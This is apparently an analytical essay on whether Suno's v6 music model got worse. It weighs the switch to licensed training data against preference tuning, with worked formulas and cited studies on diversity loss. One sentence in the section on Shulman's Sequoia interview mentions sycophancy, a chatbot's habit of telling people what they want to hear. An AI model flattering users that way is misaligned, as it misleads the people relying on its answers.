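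Nothing known about the reported agreement would stop Suno from tuning v6 towards the qualities people liked in v4.5, perhaps using preference data collected while v4.5 was in use. It is less clear whether Suno could also train v6 on songs made by v4.5, since Warner might regard that as a way to keep using the old model.

### Udio and GPT-4o

Suno's rival Udio had already faced protests from users after it settled a lawsuit with the record label Universal in October 2025. The two companies planned a joint service for 2026, and Udio stopped downloads at once. After the protests, it allowed downloads for 48 hours in early November but did not restore them permanently.

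Sacra's *Suno Leads on Commercial Ownership* argues that Udio became less attractive for commercial music when it ended user ownership, because better sound matters less when rights are restricted. Udio's users lost the freedom to take their songs elsewhere. Suno's subscribers fared better on this point because they can still download and sell songs within their monthly allowance, and they had some warning of the caps. However, they lost the models that made their songs. Neither group won a lasting reversal of the changes, which followed settlements with record labels.

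The complaint about v6 is closer to the one OpenAI faced over GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected that they preferred the older model's manner. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying users, who had it again within a week.

OpenAI could act that fast because no settlement required it to withdraw GPT-4o. AI companies usually retire models for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for people who miss an older Claude model, cites maintenance and limited capacity. Like Suno's tutorial, it offers advice on adapting to the new model. If cost is the only obstacle, enough angry customers can make an old model worth running, but Suno's subscribers would also have to change Warner's mind. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from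 ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after bringing it back.

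## Whether the change of training data lowered the quality

Some subscribers found v6 dull, and the change of training data is an obvious possible cause. Suno trained its older models on music it took from the internet, and it trained v6 on music that record companies agreed to supply. The new collection is almost certainly smaller and probably narrower, which may well have hurt v6 in less common styles. But no public evidence shows how much of any decline came from the data, and some of what early users heard points to other causes.

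### What Suno trained v6 on

Suno's account of v6 differs from the common description of it as a model trained only on licensed music. In *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten*, published in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, Schwarzkopp (2026) reported that v6 was based exclusively on licensed data, citing Shulman's launch post and an interview with Billboard. In the launch post, Shulman names Suno's partners but does not describe the training data. The misunderstanding may go back to the Warner settlement, when Suno promised "new, more advanced and licensed models", which is easy to read as a promise to use only licensed data.

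On launch day, Brody described the training data as licensed material from partners and "user data", with nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded.

Preference data cannot replace recordings. Each recorded choice between two songs contains at most one bit of information about the listener's taste. Many millions of these choices can teach a model which of its tendencies people like, but not a style of drumming absent from its training recordings. v6 therefore depends mainly on the licensed recordings for its musical range.

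Brody told Axios, however, that Suno had carried over what it learned about users' preferences from the earlier models. Users had expressed those preferences about songs from models trained on unlicensed music, so that music had some influence on how v6 sounds, even if every recording used to train v6 is licensed.

Suno's terms of service permit it to train on both what users submit and the songs it generates for them. In its explanation, Suno ruled out uploads as a source for v6 but did not separately mention generated songs. Training v6 on popular v5 songs could have given it some of v5's range, but there is no evidence that Suno did this.

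Press accounts differ on whose licensed music Suno used. Gizmodo's *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music* describes v6 as trained on content from Warner, BMG and Believe, while MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* mentions recordings from Warner and BMG. But according to Schwarzkopp, Shulman told Billboard that Suno had so far used only Warner's data. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had only begun to add BMG's. Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, a summary of a New York Times article, describes the training data as primarily Warner recordings.

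The dates support the accounts that put Warner first. Suno announced its BMG deal four weeks before the launch and its Believe deal one day before. Training, tuning and testing a model from scratch would normally take longer than that, although BMG and Believe could have supplied music before the deals were announced. The users who complained in September were probably hearing a model trained almost entirely on Warner's music.

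Brody said Warner also decided which of its music to supply, so the size of its catalogue is a poor guide to what v6 was trained on. A label may hold back a recording because the artist objects or because the track contains samples that belong to someone else. This is speculation, but if Warner left out tracks with complicated rights, hip-hop and dance music would have suffered more than most genres because they use so many samples.

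Suno has not published the number of hours of audio in the training data, the mix of genres or the proportion that is licensed. The Next Web called the lack of detail a significant gap for a launch that relied on the difference between licensed and disputed models. When Engadget asked how the new models worked, Brody declined to give specifics.

The new training data may still include some unlicensed music. AInauten's *Suno releases its first AI music model made with record industry help*, a short summary of Brody's interview with The Verge, quotes him as saying that the new data "does not include the same data that our previous models were trained on", but adds that it is unclear whether the new data is completely free of dubiously obtained content.

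Brody's sentence cannot be literally true of every song. Warner sued Suno because it believed Suno's older data included Warner recordings, so many of the same songs are probably in the new data, in files that Warner supplied. The sentence also does not rule out unlicensed recordings that were new to Suno. There is no sign that Suno used any, and scraping more music during several lawsuits would have been reckless.

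### What Suno trained the older models on

Suno has disclosed more about the training data for its older models, mostly because it was being sued. According to 404 Media, it told a court that the data covered "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, or tens of millions of recordings. On 1 September 2026, eight days before it released v6, it admitted in a court filing that it had obtained audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free program for downloading videos. Suno maintains that its use of copyrighted recordings was fair use, and it disputes the labels' right to bring the YouTube claim.

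The leak that 404 Media reported gives a more detailed picture. A hacker obtained source code in which Suno's engineers had noted the size of several datasets:

| Dataset name in the code | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| freesound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |
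| Total | 381,813 |

Playing all of it would take more than 43 years. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, about 70 percent came from YouTube. Some of the rest is unlike a record label's catalogue. Pond5 sells stock music for videos, IMSLP is a library of mostly classical scores and recordings, and Jamendo offers songs by independent musicians.

The datasets may overlap, so the true total could be lower. But the list probably also leaves out a lot. Another file listed 2,013,545 clips in the YouTube Music collection. If that count covers the same 113,879 hours, the average clip lasted 3.4 minutes, about the length of a pop song. At that length, the whole list would amount to 6.7 million songs, well short of the tens of millions that Suno admitted to.

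The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, so it is evidence about v4 and earlier models. Suno released v4.5, the model some users most wanted back, in May 2025, and could have added or dropped a lot of training music by then.

### Whether the new collection is smaller and narrower

The case against the new data comes down to a short argument:

1. Suno trained v6 on a smaller or narrower collection of music than the older models.
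2. A model that learns from less music, or from a narrower range of it, makes duller songs.
3. The songs v6 makes are duller.
4. The change of data is therefore the cause.

The subscribers are very likely right about the size of the training data. Suno had previously collected "essentially all" of the music available online, which included most of Warner's released recordings. Warner would have had to supply about 6.7 million songs to match the leaked list alone. The main doubt is how much of the old collection Suno used. Developers often gather far more data than they keep, and Suno could have trained v5 on a carefully chosen fraction.

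It is harder to judge whether the new collection is narrower, because a major label's catalogue is broad. Gizmodo names Madonna, Charli XCX and Bruno Mars among Warner's artists, but Warner also owns a large classical label and the metal label Roadrunner. Warner's catalogue still lacks most of the music that was never released commercially, or that came out through small labels in countries where Warner does little business. Suno's older models could learn from that music if someone had put it on YouTube.

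A loss of this kind would affect rare genres much more than common ones. If a style makes up 0.1 percent of all music, cutting a collection from 10 million recordings to 500,000 would reduce the examples of that style from 10,000 to 500. Pop, at perhaps 30 percent, would fall from 3 million examples to 150,000, which is still plenty. With only a few hundred examples of a rare style, a model will tend to fill the gaps with features of more common ones, and the songs will sound generic to anyone who knows the style well.

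Shulman's description of the older models suggests where a decline might appear. Before v6, he told Sequoia Capital that Suno was very good at country and pop, perhaps because they are more formulaic. In its weaker genres, he said, it made a lot of bad music, but a patient user could find something amazing. He also mentioned trap with a sitar and music that uses notes between the usual twelve. If the new training data caused a decline, v6 should sound about as good as v5.5 in mainstream pop and noticeably worse in styles like these. Comparing the two models by genre would also test Suno's promise of polished results in every genre.

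Believe's music could fill some of the gaps, since the company works with independent artists in many countries. But participation is voluntary, as MusicRadar notes, so the artists who agree may not be typical of the rest.

The licensed data may also have higher fidelity. YouTube's compression discards some audio detail, whereas Warner can supply original masters. A model trained on fewer but cleaner recordings might well produce clearer sound and less surprising music. The Product Hunt tester described something close to this when comparing v6 with the older models. This fits the data explanation, but tuning a model towards popular taste could produce the same combination.

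### Whether less music makes a duller model

Two research models from 2023 offer the best-known comparison. Google's MusicLM, described by Agostinelli, Denk, Borsos and colleagues (2023) in *MusicLM*, learned from 280,000 hours of music. Meta's MusicGen, described by Copet, Kreuk, Gat and colleagues (2023) in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, learned from 20,000 hours, all of it owned by Meta or licensed. The Meta team asked listeners to rate samples from both on a scale from 1 to 100:

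| Model | Hours of training music | Sound quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | 280,000 | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| MusicGen, 300 million parameters | 20,000 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| MusicGen, 1.5 billion parameters | 20,000 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| MusicGen, 3.3 billion parameters | 20,000 | 84.8 | 82.5 |

The largest version of MusicGen scored 4.3 points higher than MusicLM on sound quality, although it was trained on one fourteenth as much music. The three versions of MusicGen were trained on the same collection, yet their quality scores differ by up to 6.4 points. So a company can plausibly switch to a much smaller licensed collection and still improve its scores by changing the model.

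This is only moderately reassuring about v6. The two teams used different designs as well as different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 260,000 extra hours. The raters judged the quality of individual short samples, and a model can do well on that test even if its songs all sound alike. In addition, MusicGen makes instrumental music, while Suno's subscribers want full songs with singing, and many of their complaints are about melody and expression.

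MusicGen cannot sing convincingly because its developers kept vocals out of its training data. Stable Audio Open, a 2024 model from Stability AI, has the same weakness. The company trained it on about 7,300 hours of audio under Creative Commons licences (Evans, Parker, Carr and colleagues, *Stable Audio Open*, 2024). Of the 486,492 recordings, 97 percent came from Freesound, a library made up largely of sound effects and short samples, and the other 13,874 came from a music archive. In both cases, the kind of audio limited the model more obviously than the amount did.

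Research on neglected genres supports this. *Music for All* (Mehta, Chauhan, Djanibekov and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5.7 percent of the hours in existing music datasets came from non-Western genres. The researchers then trained MusicGen and another model, Mustango, further on Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam. The results were promising, but small datasets were not an easy fix. If v6 lost a style when Suno changed the data, a few hundred new recordings might not restore it.

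The mathematics of scaling helps to separate the amount of data from its range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how well text models predict the next token. They found that the error L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D roughly as follows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little data. β is estimated at about 0.28, so cutting the data to a tenth nearly doubles the data term, because 10^0.28 is about 1.9. If that term was small to begin with, the total error rises only a little.

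The same work suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter as an efficient ratio. At that ratio, a music model with 3.3 billion parameters, the size of the largest MusicGen, would need 66 billion tokens. If a codec turns each second of music into 480 tokens, that is about 38,000 hours, or 670,000 songs. A major label could plausibly supply that many. The figure is only a rough guide, because developers often train well beyond this ratio and the efficient ratio for music may differ from that for text. Still, it makes it doubtful that v6 had too little music to train on.

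Suno could also train on the same music more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training text models on the same data up to four times was almost as good as using new data. But repetition cannot add a style that is missing from the data, so the subscribers' argument is much stronger if it rests on the range of music in the new collection rather than the number of hours.

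Comparisons with other licensed products cannot settle whether the change of training data lowered the quality of Suno's models. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic speech, released a music generator in August 2025 after making training deals with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. If listeners preferred it to Suno v5, that would prove that a company can build a good model from licensed music, but not show what Suno lost by changing its own data, because the two companies' models differ in almost everything else.

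### Brody's reply

Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be better than its predecessors without any recordings from Universal or Sony. He replied that a lot of what improves these models is "actually not the data it is trained on". He credited research, the design of the models and the way Suno tunes them to users' preferences.

The MusicGen results make this believable, and Shulman had said something similar months earlier. Asked how much of Suno's progress came from more computing power and data, he told Sequoia Capital that music is "really not a scale problem". But his reasons were mainly about model size. He said that scale helps less in music than in text and that small models respond faster. None of this shows what happens when a developer replaces a very broad collection of music with one label's selection.

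Both men have a clear interest in playing down the importance of training data. Suno had to persuade subscribers that v6 was an upgrade while removing the music used to train the models they already liked. It was also still negotiating with rights holders, and it could argue for paying them less if data mattered little. Shulman gave his interview after the Warner settlement, so he already knew that Suno would have to replace its models.

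The same claim could hurt Suno in court. In fair-use cases, US courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work, which can include a market for licences. If Suno's best model was trained on licensed music, Universal and Sony can argue that such a market exists and that Suno could have used it from the start. That Brody makes the claim publicly despite this risk is slight evidence that he believes it.

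Suno's earlier behaviour is harder to reconcile with what he said. Its engineers gathered nearly every decent music file they could find, and built separate pipelines for YouTube, Deezer, Pond5 and other sites. In 2023 and 2024 they evidently thought more music was worth the trouble. They may have changed their minds as the tuning improved, or they may have collected so much because it cost them so little.

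Brody also said that training without Universal's and Sony's recordings was part of making partners and the industry more comfortable with Suno. That is a sensible reason to change the data, but it gives no cause to expect better songs. His explanation of the improvement covered "a lot" of it, not all, so he could be right even if subscribers did lose something with the new data, as they could be right to say.

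### Why one release cannot identify the cause

No one has proven that v6 makes duller songs than v5.5, and even if it does, Suno changed too much at once for anyone to blame the training data with confidence. It also changed the model's design, its tuning and, through the Variety slider, the wording of users' prompts. The new models are also faster, and users can hear a song within seconds of asking for it, according to Engadget. Models often gain speed by doing less computation for each song, which can lower quality. The more expensive Max Mode shows that Suno can put more effort into a song than it does by default.

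Suppose listeners rated v6 six points below v5.5. Ignoring any interaction between the changes, the fall would be the sum of their separate effects, and very different causes could produce it:

| Possible explanation | Data | Design | Tuning | Prompt rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data is mainly to blame | −8 | +3 | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| The tuning is mainly to blame | 0 | +3 | −8 | −1 | −6 |
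| The data helped a little | +2 | +1 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

These numbers are invented. Someone comparing v5.5 and v6 can learn only the values in the last column, however carefully they listen.

A good result for v6 would be just as ambiguous. If the new data lowered quality by five points and the new design raised it by eight, v6 would score three points higher than v5.5. Suno could truthfully call that an improvement, even though a version of v6 trained on the old data would have been better still. The effect of the data is the difference between v6 and that hypothetical version, not between v6 and v5.5.

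Brody described the whole v6 family as trained on the new data, so v6 and v6-wild presumably learned from much the same music. Yet the Product Hunt tester found v6 a bit generic and v6-wild much more interesting. If that difference holds up, the data cannot be the only reason v6 sounded bland, and Suno must have made it more predictable than v6-wild through design, tuning or the way it draws tokens.

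This clue comes from only one tester, who still ranked v4.5 above v6-wild for creative composition. The new training data might have lowered the best quality either model could reach, and the tuning might have lowered the flagship's quality further.

### An experiment that would isolate the data

Suno could separate these effects by training several models with the same design, the same amount of computation and the same tuning recipe, and changing only the recordings:

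| Model | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| A | The full collection used for the older models |
| B | A random sample of that collection, cut to the size of the licensed one |
| C | The licensed collection used for v6 |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of having less music. Comparing B with C, which learn from equal amounts, would show the effect of replacing a cross-section of the internet with Warner's selection. If A and B sounded alike and C was duller, the problem would be the range of the music, and Suno could fix it by licensing the missing styles. If B was already duller than A, Suno would need more music of every kind.

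Training is partly random, so Suno would have to train each model more than once to be sure that a difference was not due to chance. It would also need to compare the models genre by genre, since an average dominated by pop could hide a loss in rare styles. Every model should receive the same prompt.

Tuning all three models on Suno's preference data might favour A, because much of that data came from people choosing between songs by the older models, which A's songs would resemble. Suno could therefore compare the models both before and after tuning. If C was as varied as A before tuning but duller afterwards, the cause would be how the old tuning recipe worked on the new music, rather than the training data alone.

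Suno may already have run something like this. It knew in November 2025 that it would have to change its data, so it had good reason to try the licensed music on its existing design first. If it did, the results would largely answer the subscribers. Running the full experiment now would be risky, because Suno would have to copy the disputed recordings again for models A and B while Universal and Sony are suing it over them.

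Researchers outside Suno could run a smaller version of this comparison, because Meta has published MusicGen's training code. They could train one model on a broad collection and another on a single label's catalogue, if a label agreed to cooperate. The result would apply to Suno only by analogy.

Suno could run a cheaper test by adding the BMG and Believe recordings to v6, without changing its design or tuning, and comparing the model before and after. A clear improvement in the styles those companies cover would suggest that the original Warner selection was too narrow. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against that explanation, since the new partners might supply more of the same kinds of music.

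### What a proven loss would mean

If such an experiment found that the licensed data had made the songs worse, subscribers could fairly say that they were paying the same price for a product Suno had knowingly weakened. Suno probably cannot restore the old models, so the most realistic demand subscribers could make would be for Suno to license more music. Brody has said that further deals are "absolutely our goal", so Suno wants this too.

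If the change were proven to have lowered quality, rights holders would treat the loss as a measure of how much the older models owed to recordings that Suno never paid for. The AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter for musicians who use AI, argues similarly that Suno "extracted maximum value from unlicensed data first" and turned to licensing when the legal risk became too great. On this view, the v4.5 model that some subscribers miss was so good partly because Suno trained it on recordings it had not paid for. The newsletter also notes that Shulman has apologised for how Suno gathered its data while still defending the practice as fair use.

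Suno could use the same result to argue that people get better tools when developers are allowed to train on all music, and that relying on separate licences leaves out the small and unusual artists whom no major label represents. This is a reasonable argument about the range of music, but it does not justify leaving those artists unpaid. Suno would also have to admit that v6 was worse than it could have been, after calling it the best yet.

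Neither side could easily turn the loss into a sum of money for a particular label. The difference between models A and C would measure the value of all the missing recordings together. Universal's pop records might add almost nothing to a model already trained on Warner's, because it would learn much the same things from both catalogues. By that reasoning, Universal, Sony or Warner could each lose its claim to have improved the songs if the other labels' catalogues were counted first, even though a model trained without any of the three would probably be much worse at pop. The recordings whose loss most reduced v6's quality may belong to people who are not suing anyone, such as an amateur sitar player with a YouTube channel.

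## Whether tuning to average taste made the songs generic

Tuning a music model towards the songs most people choose makes it produce more songs like those and fewer of other kinds. Its output can become both more polished and more alike, even if the recordings it learned from stay the same. This is the main alternative to blaming the licensed data. It accounts well for the complaint about generic songs, but Suno also tuned its older models on preferences, so it explains a decline only if something about the tuning changed.

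### What Suno has said about average taste

The most direct statement comes from Brody, as paraphrased by the newsletter Roo Knows. It reports that he described the problem v6-wild was meant to address as a model overfitting to what people enjoy on average, which pulls its output towards pop. The newsletter adds that Suno tuned v6-wild less closely to average preference, which makes it less reliable by design. "Overfitting" may be Brody's word or the newsletter's, and it is unclear whether he meant v6, the older models or music models in general.

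Brody's comments in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner and BMG* support the same conclusion. He said Suno had heard "time and time again" that musicians and producers are "often not looking for the single best output of the music model" and want "a brainstorming partner" instead. Those musicians must have been talking mostly about the older models, since v6 was only just coming out. So the problem v6-wild was meant to solve probably existed before v6.

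Brody told Engadget that the most important ingredient in v6 was the research that went into fine-tuning the models to be "subjectively the best models on the market". In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe* (2026), he ranked what the team had learned about users' wishes above the training data.

Shulman had been just as enthusiastic before v6. Sonya Huang, who interviewed him for Sequoia Capital, suggested that Suno could rely on preference data much more than the makers of text models can. They worry about sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear. "A hundred percent," Shulman replied. He has a point, because a song can't be false the way a chatbot's pleasing answer can. But a music model can still please people by making only safe songs. Shulman said in the same interview that no two people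 will agree on every song, which makes it hard to tune one model for everybody.

Suno also cannot tell from preference data whether a user choosing between two songs wished the songs were less alike. Training on millions of such choices could teach a model to make good individual songs without ever rewarding it for variety.

### How tuning narrows a model

Suno has not disclosed how it tunes its models, so what follows is the standard method. The developer first trains a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict how much they will like a given output. The developer then adjusts the original model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started:

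maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here y is a song, r(y) is its predicted reward, p₀ is the original model and p is the tuned one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β means hard tuning. The exact solution is:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A song's tuned probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

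Suppose a vague prompt leaves the style open, and the original model answers with pop half the time, folk 30 percent of the time and something experimental 20 percent of the time. Listeners' choices give these styles rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 0.25, the weights are 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3 for pop, 0.3 × e² = 2.2 for folk and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2 for experimental music. Dividing each by their total of 29.7 gives about 92, 7.5 and 0.7 percent. Other values of β give:

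| Tuning | Pop | Folk | Experimental | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 2.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 1.9 |
| β = 0.25 | 92% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.002% | 1.0 |

The effective number of styles is the number of equally common styles that would give the same variety, calculated as the exponential of the entropy. Experimental music scores lower in this example, though nobody dislikes it. Yet at β = 0.25, a user would have to generate about 150 songs on average to hear one experimental song, up from five before.

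Tuning to average taste affects songs even when the prompt names a style, because the model still has to choose a melody, a singer, a chord sequence and a drum pattern, and tuning favours the popular choice for each. A song can be recognisably jazz but lack most of what would have surprised a jazz listener.

### How a small majority can take over

The rewards in that example came from nowhere, but real ones come from choices, and this is where average taste enters. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that a listener prefers A to B:

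P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If 60 percent of listeners prefer A to B, the rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that made A and B equally often before tuning will then make A 60 percent of the time at β = 1, which matches the listeners' split. It will make A 83 percent of the time at β = 0.25 and 98 percent at β = 0.1. The 40 percent who prefer B may feel strongly about it, but a single reward shared by all listeners reflects only how many prefer each song.

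Suno's system should soften this, because both songs in a pair come from the same prompt and users rarely choose between jazz and pop directly. Someone who asks for jazz picks the better of two jazz songs, and a reward model that takes the prompt into account could learn what jazz fans like. The pull towards pop would then have to come from features shared across genres, such as a clear hook or a loud lead vocal. If most of the choices come from requests for pop, the reward model may learn to score those features highly in every genre. This is a guess about Suno's system, but it would fit what Brody reportedly said.

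The effect also depends on whose taste makes up the average. More than 100 million people have used Suno, Axios reports, and only a small fraction pay for it. A Premier subscriber who uses every credit on ordinary requests can compare about 1,000 pairs of songs a month, and a free user about 150. Free users would therefore supply most of the choices if at least seven were active for every such subscriber. Suno has not said how it weights the two groups. But the people complaining in September were paying customers, some with unusual tastes and long experience, and the average listener may be quite unlike them.

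Familiarity could narrow the output further, even if everyone had identical taste. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues argue that people who rate text tend to favour what feels typical, apart from its quality. If the reward includes a bonus of α × ln p₀(y) for typicality, the solution becomes:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Because the exponent is above 1, tuning makes common outputs more common even when they are no better than the others. If three equally good styles start at 50, 30 and 20 percent and α equals β, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 66, 24 and 11 percent. The evidence for this bias comes from language models, but it is plausible for music too, since people often like a song more once they know it.

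A model could predict average taste perfectly and still be dull. That isn't quite overfitting in the statistical sense, which means learning accidents of a particular dataset. Overfitting may also happen, if the music model produces songs that the reward model scores highly but people don't enjoy. More preference data would help with overfitting, but it would only make the estimate of average taste more precise.

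### What happened in experiments

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin, Verzetti and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that preference tuning works for music. The Google researchers tuned one version of MusicLM with automatic scores for sound quality and match to the prompt, another with 300,000 of users' choices between pairs of clips, and a third with both in turn. Human raters preferred all three to the original and liked the third best. The researchers also found that sound quality and match to the prompt explained only part of what people preferred.

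That is good evidence for Brody's claim that tuning improves a model, but it does not address the subscribers' complaint, because a rater who compares two clips at a time cannot notice that a model's hundredth clip resembles its first.

The best-known evidence of lost diversity comes from text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2023) compared language models trained only on example answers with models then tuned on human preferences. The models, including one with 7 billion parameters, were trained to summarise posts and follow instructions. The preference-tuned models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one input were much more alike. On some measures, their answers to different inputs were also more alike, which suggests a tendency towards a single style.

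When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for leaving the original model, the lost diversity did not come back, although under the formula a heavier penalty should preserve variety. Training only approximates the formula's exact solution, so Suno could not count on restoring variety by increasing the penalty alone.

A 2025 experiment comes much closer to the complaint about v6. For *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm tuned a model that composes piano music as notes. They turned each piece into audio and rewarded the model according to its score from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a system trained to predict how people would rate a recording. In a listening study with 14 participants, the tuned model's pieces got higher average ratings. When the researchers tuned the model too far, its output became dramatically less diverse. So tuning for general appeal can make a model's music better liked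 but less varied, even if its original training data stays the same. However, the study used solo piano and automated ratings, while Suno makes songs with vocals and learns from people's choices.

Other music researchers have tuned models for variety. *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (2025), by Cideron, Agostinelli, Ferret and colleagues, addresses a drawback of guidance, a technique that makes a model follow its prompt more closely but also makes its outputs more alike. The researchers trained MusicLM to imitate its own guided output while also rewarding it when clips made from the same prompt differed. They then blended the internal weights of a model trained for quality with those of a model trained for diversity, and could adjust the balance by changing the proportions. Human evaluators found that the blend offered a better combination of quality and diversity than ordinary guidance.

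*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer, Sojoudi and Bryan, 2025) tuned a music model with 20 rewards, including the Vendi score, which measures the variety of a whole set of outputs, much like the effective number of styles above. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to produce generic songs, but it tends to when the reward scores each song separately and nobody adds a reward for variety.

### What v6-wild is for

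Brody's distinction between the best single output and a brainstorming partner has a simple mathematical form. Someone who wants one finished song cares about the average quality. Someone who generates ten songs and keeps the best cares about the spread as well. Suppose a listener would score the flagship's songs at 70 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and v6-wild's at 60 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best song is:

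| Songs generated | Best from the flagship | Best from v6-wild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 73 | 68 |
| 4 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 78 | 83 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any model with a lower average and a wide enough spread. The flagship would win a preference test that compared one song from each model here, but a songwriter who makes ten at a time would do better with v6-wild. This may partly explain why Shulman found preference scores a poor guide to how much users loved a new model.

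Lighter tuning would fit Suno's description of v6-wild as a model that blends genres and strays from the prompt. People tend to choose songs that do what they asked and have no obvious faults, so a model tuned less on their preferences should follow prompts less closely and produce faulty songs more often. Roo Knows also connects lighter tuning to the experience of the launch-day tester who found many v6-wild songs broken.

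Suno could also have built such a model without changing the tuning, by sampling the flagship's tokens at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 2, the 92, 7.5 and 0.7 percent of the earlier example become about 73, 21 and 6 percent. The songs would be more varied and more often broken. Brody's reported remark is the main reason to think that Suno did more than this.

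### Which complaints the explanation fits

The Product Hunt tester found that v6 had better sound but blander music, as one would expect from tuning if most people choose clean recordings and familiar tunes. The tester's preference for v6-wild also fits this explanation if Suno tuned that model less. The licensed data alone would not explain why v6-wild sounded more interesting.

Tuning to average taste is a poor explanation for muffled sound. Most people will pick a clear song over a muffled one, so preference tuning should make muffling rarer. Tuning might not correct the fault if users mostly listened on phone speakers or chose after a few seconds, but nothing suggests they did. If v6 does sound muffled in some genres, the codec, the faster generation or the recordings are more likely causes.

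Tuning to average taste may explain some of the "soulless" singing. A voice that cracks or drags behind the beat will delight some listeners and annoy others, so a reward averaged over all of them may favour a smooth voice that nobody minds. The studies of diversity did not test expressive singing, so this is only a plausible extension of their results.

### Whether Suno tuned v6 harder

If Suno tuned v4.5 on preferences and some subscribers love it, preference tuning alone cannot be what they dislike about v6. Suno must have tuned v6 more heavily, tuned it differently, or applied the same tuning to a model that responded worse to it.

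It is plausible that Suno tuned v6 harder than v4.5. By September 2026, it had collected 16 more months of choices than when it released v4.5. With more data, a developer can rely more on the reward model and lower β, and a company that judges its models by preference tests has a reason to do so. Brody's emphasis on tuning is consistent with this, but Suno has not published β or a comparable figure for any model.

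The order of the complaints slightly favours a gradual cause, such as tuning, over the licensed data alone. If Suno tuned each release somewhat harder than the one before, the music should have become gradually more predictable from v4.5 onwards, whereas if the licensed data were the whole cause, the trouble should have started with v6. The fondness for v4.5 and the complaints about v5.5 in August fit a gradual cause better. This evidence is weak because Suno presumably changed other things in those releases, and some people miss any model they have got used to.

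New training recordings could also have narrowed Suno's output even if the tuning stayed the same, because the formula multiplies the untuned model's probabilities. Suppose the new recordings shifted those probabilities from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 70, 20 and 10. With the same rewards and β at 0.25, experimental songs would fall from 0.7 percent of the output to 0.25 percent. A modest loss of range in the training data would become a larger loss in what users heard. The narrowing could not then be blamed on the data or the tuning alone, since each would have increased the other's effect.

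Suno could test whether harder preference tuning made v6 sound generic by generating songs from v6 and v4.5, each before and after tuning, and measuring how much variety each model lost. If both lost about the same share, harder tuning would not be the reason. Suno would not need to retrain either model if it kept the untuned versions, but running v4.5 again, even internally, might raise questions under the Warner settlement.

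Subscribers would be better off if tuning were the cause, because Suno could correct it without the old recordings. It could tune the flagship more lightly, reward differences between the two songs it returns, or let users choose a point between v6 and v6-wild by blending the two models, as in the MusicLM research. It could also give more weight to each subscriber's own choices and less to everyone else's. The My Taste feature in v5.5 was a step in that direction, but it learned a subscriber's favourite genres and moods, which is far less specific than learning which odd melodies they would keep.

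## Whether the decline can be heard in a fair comparison

Blind tests suggest that listeners prefer v6 to the older models, so a general fall in quality looks unlikely, although no known test has compared v6 directly with v5.5. But the tests compared single songs, so they could not show whether v6's songs are too alike. They also provide little evidence about subscribers who had refined their prompts on an older model.

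### Habit and saved favourites

Users could hear a decline even if v6 were just as good, because they lost a model they had learned to prompt. Someone who used v4.5 from its release had 16 months to try different prompt wordings and keep the best. Some of those wordings were good in general, perhaps because they named the right instruments, but others worked because of quirks in how v4.5 responded and may not help with v6.

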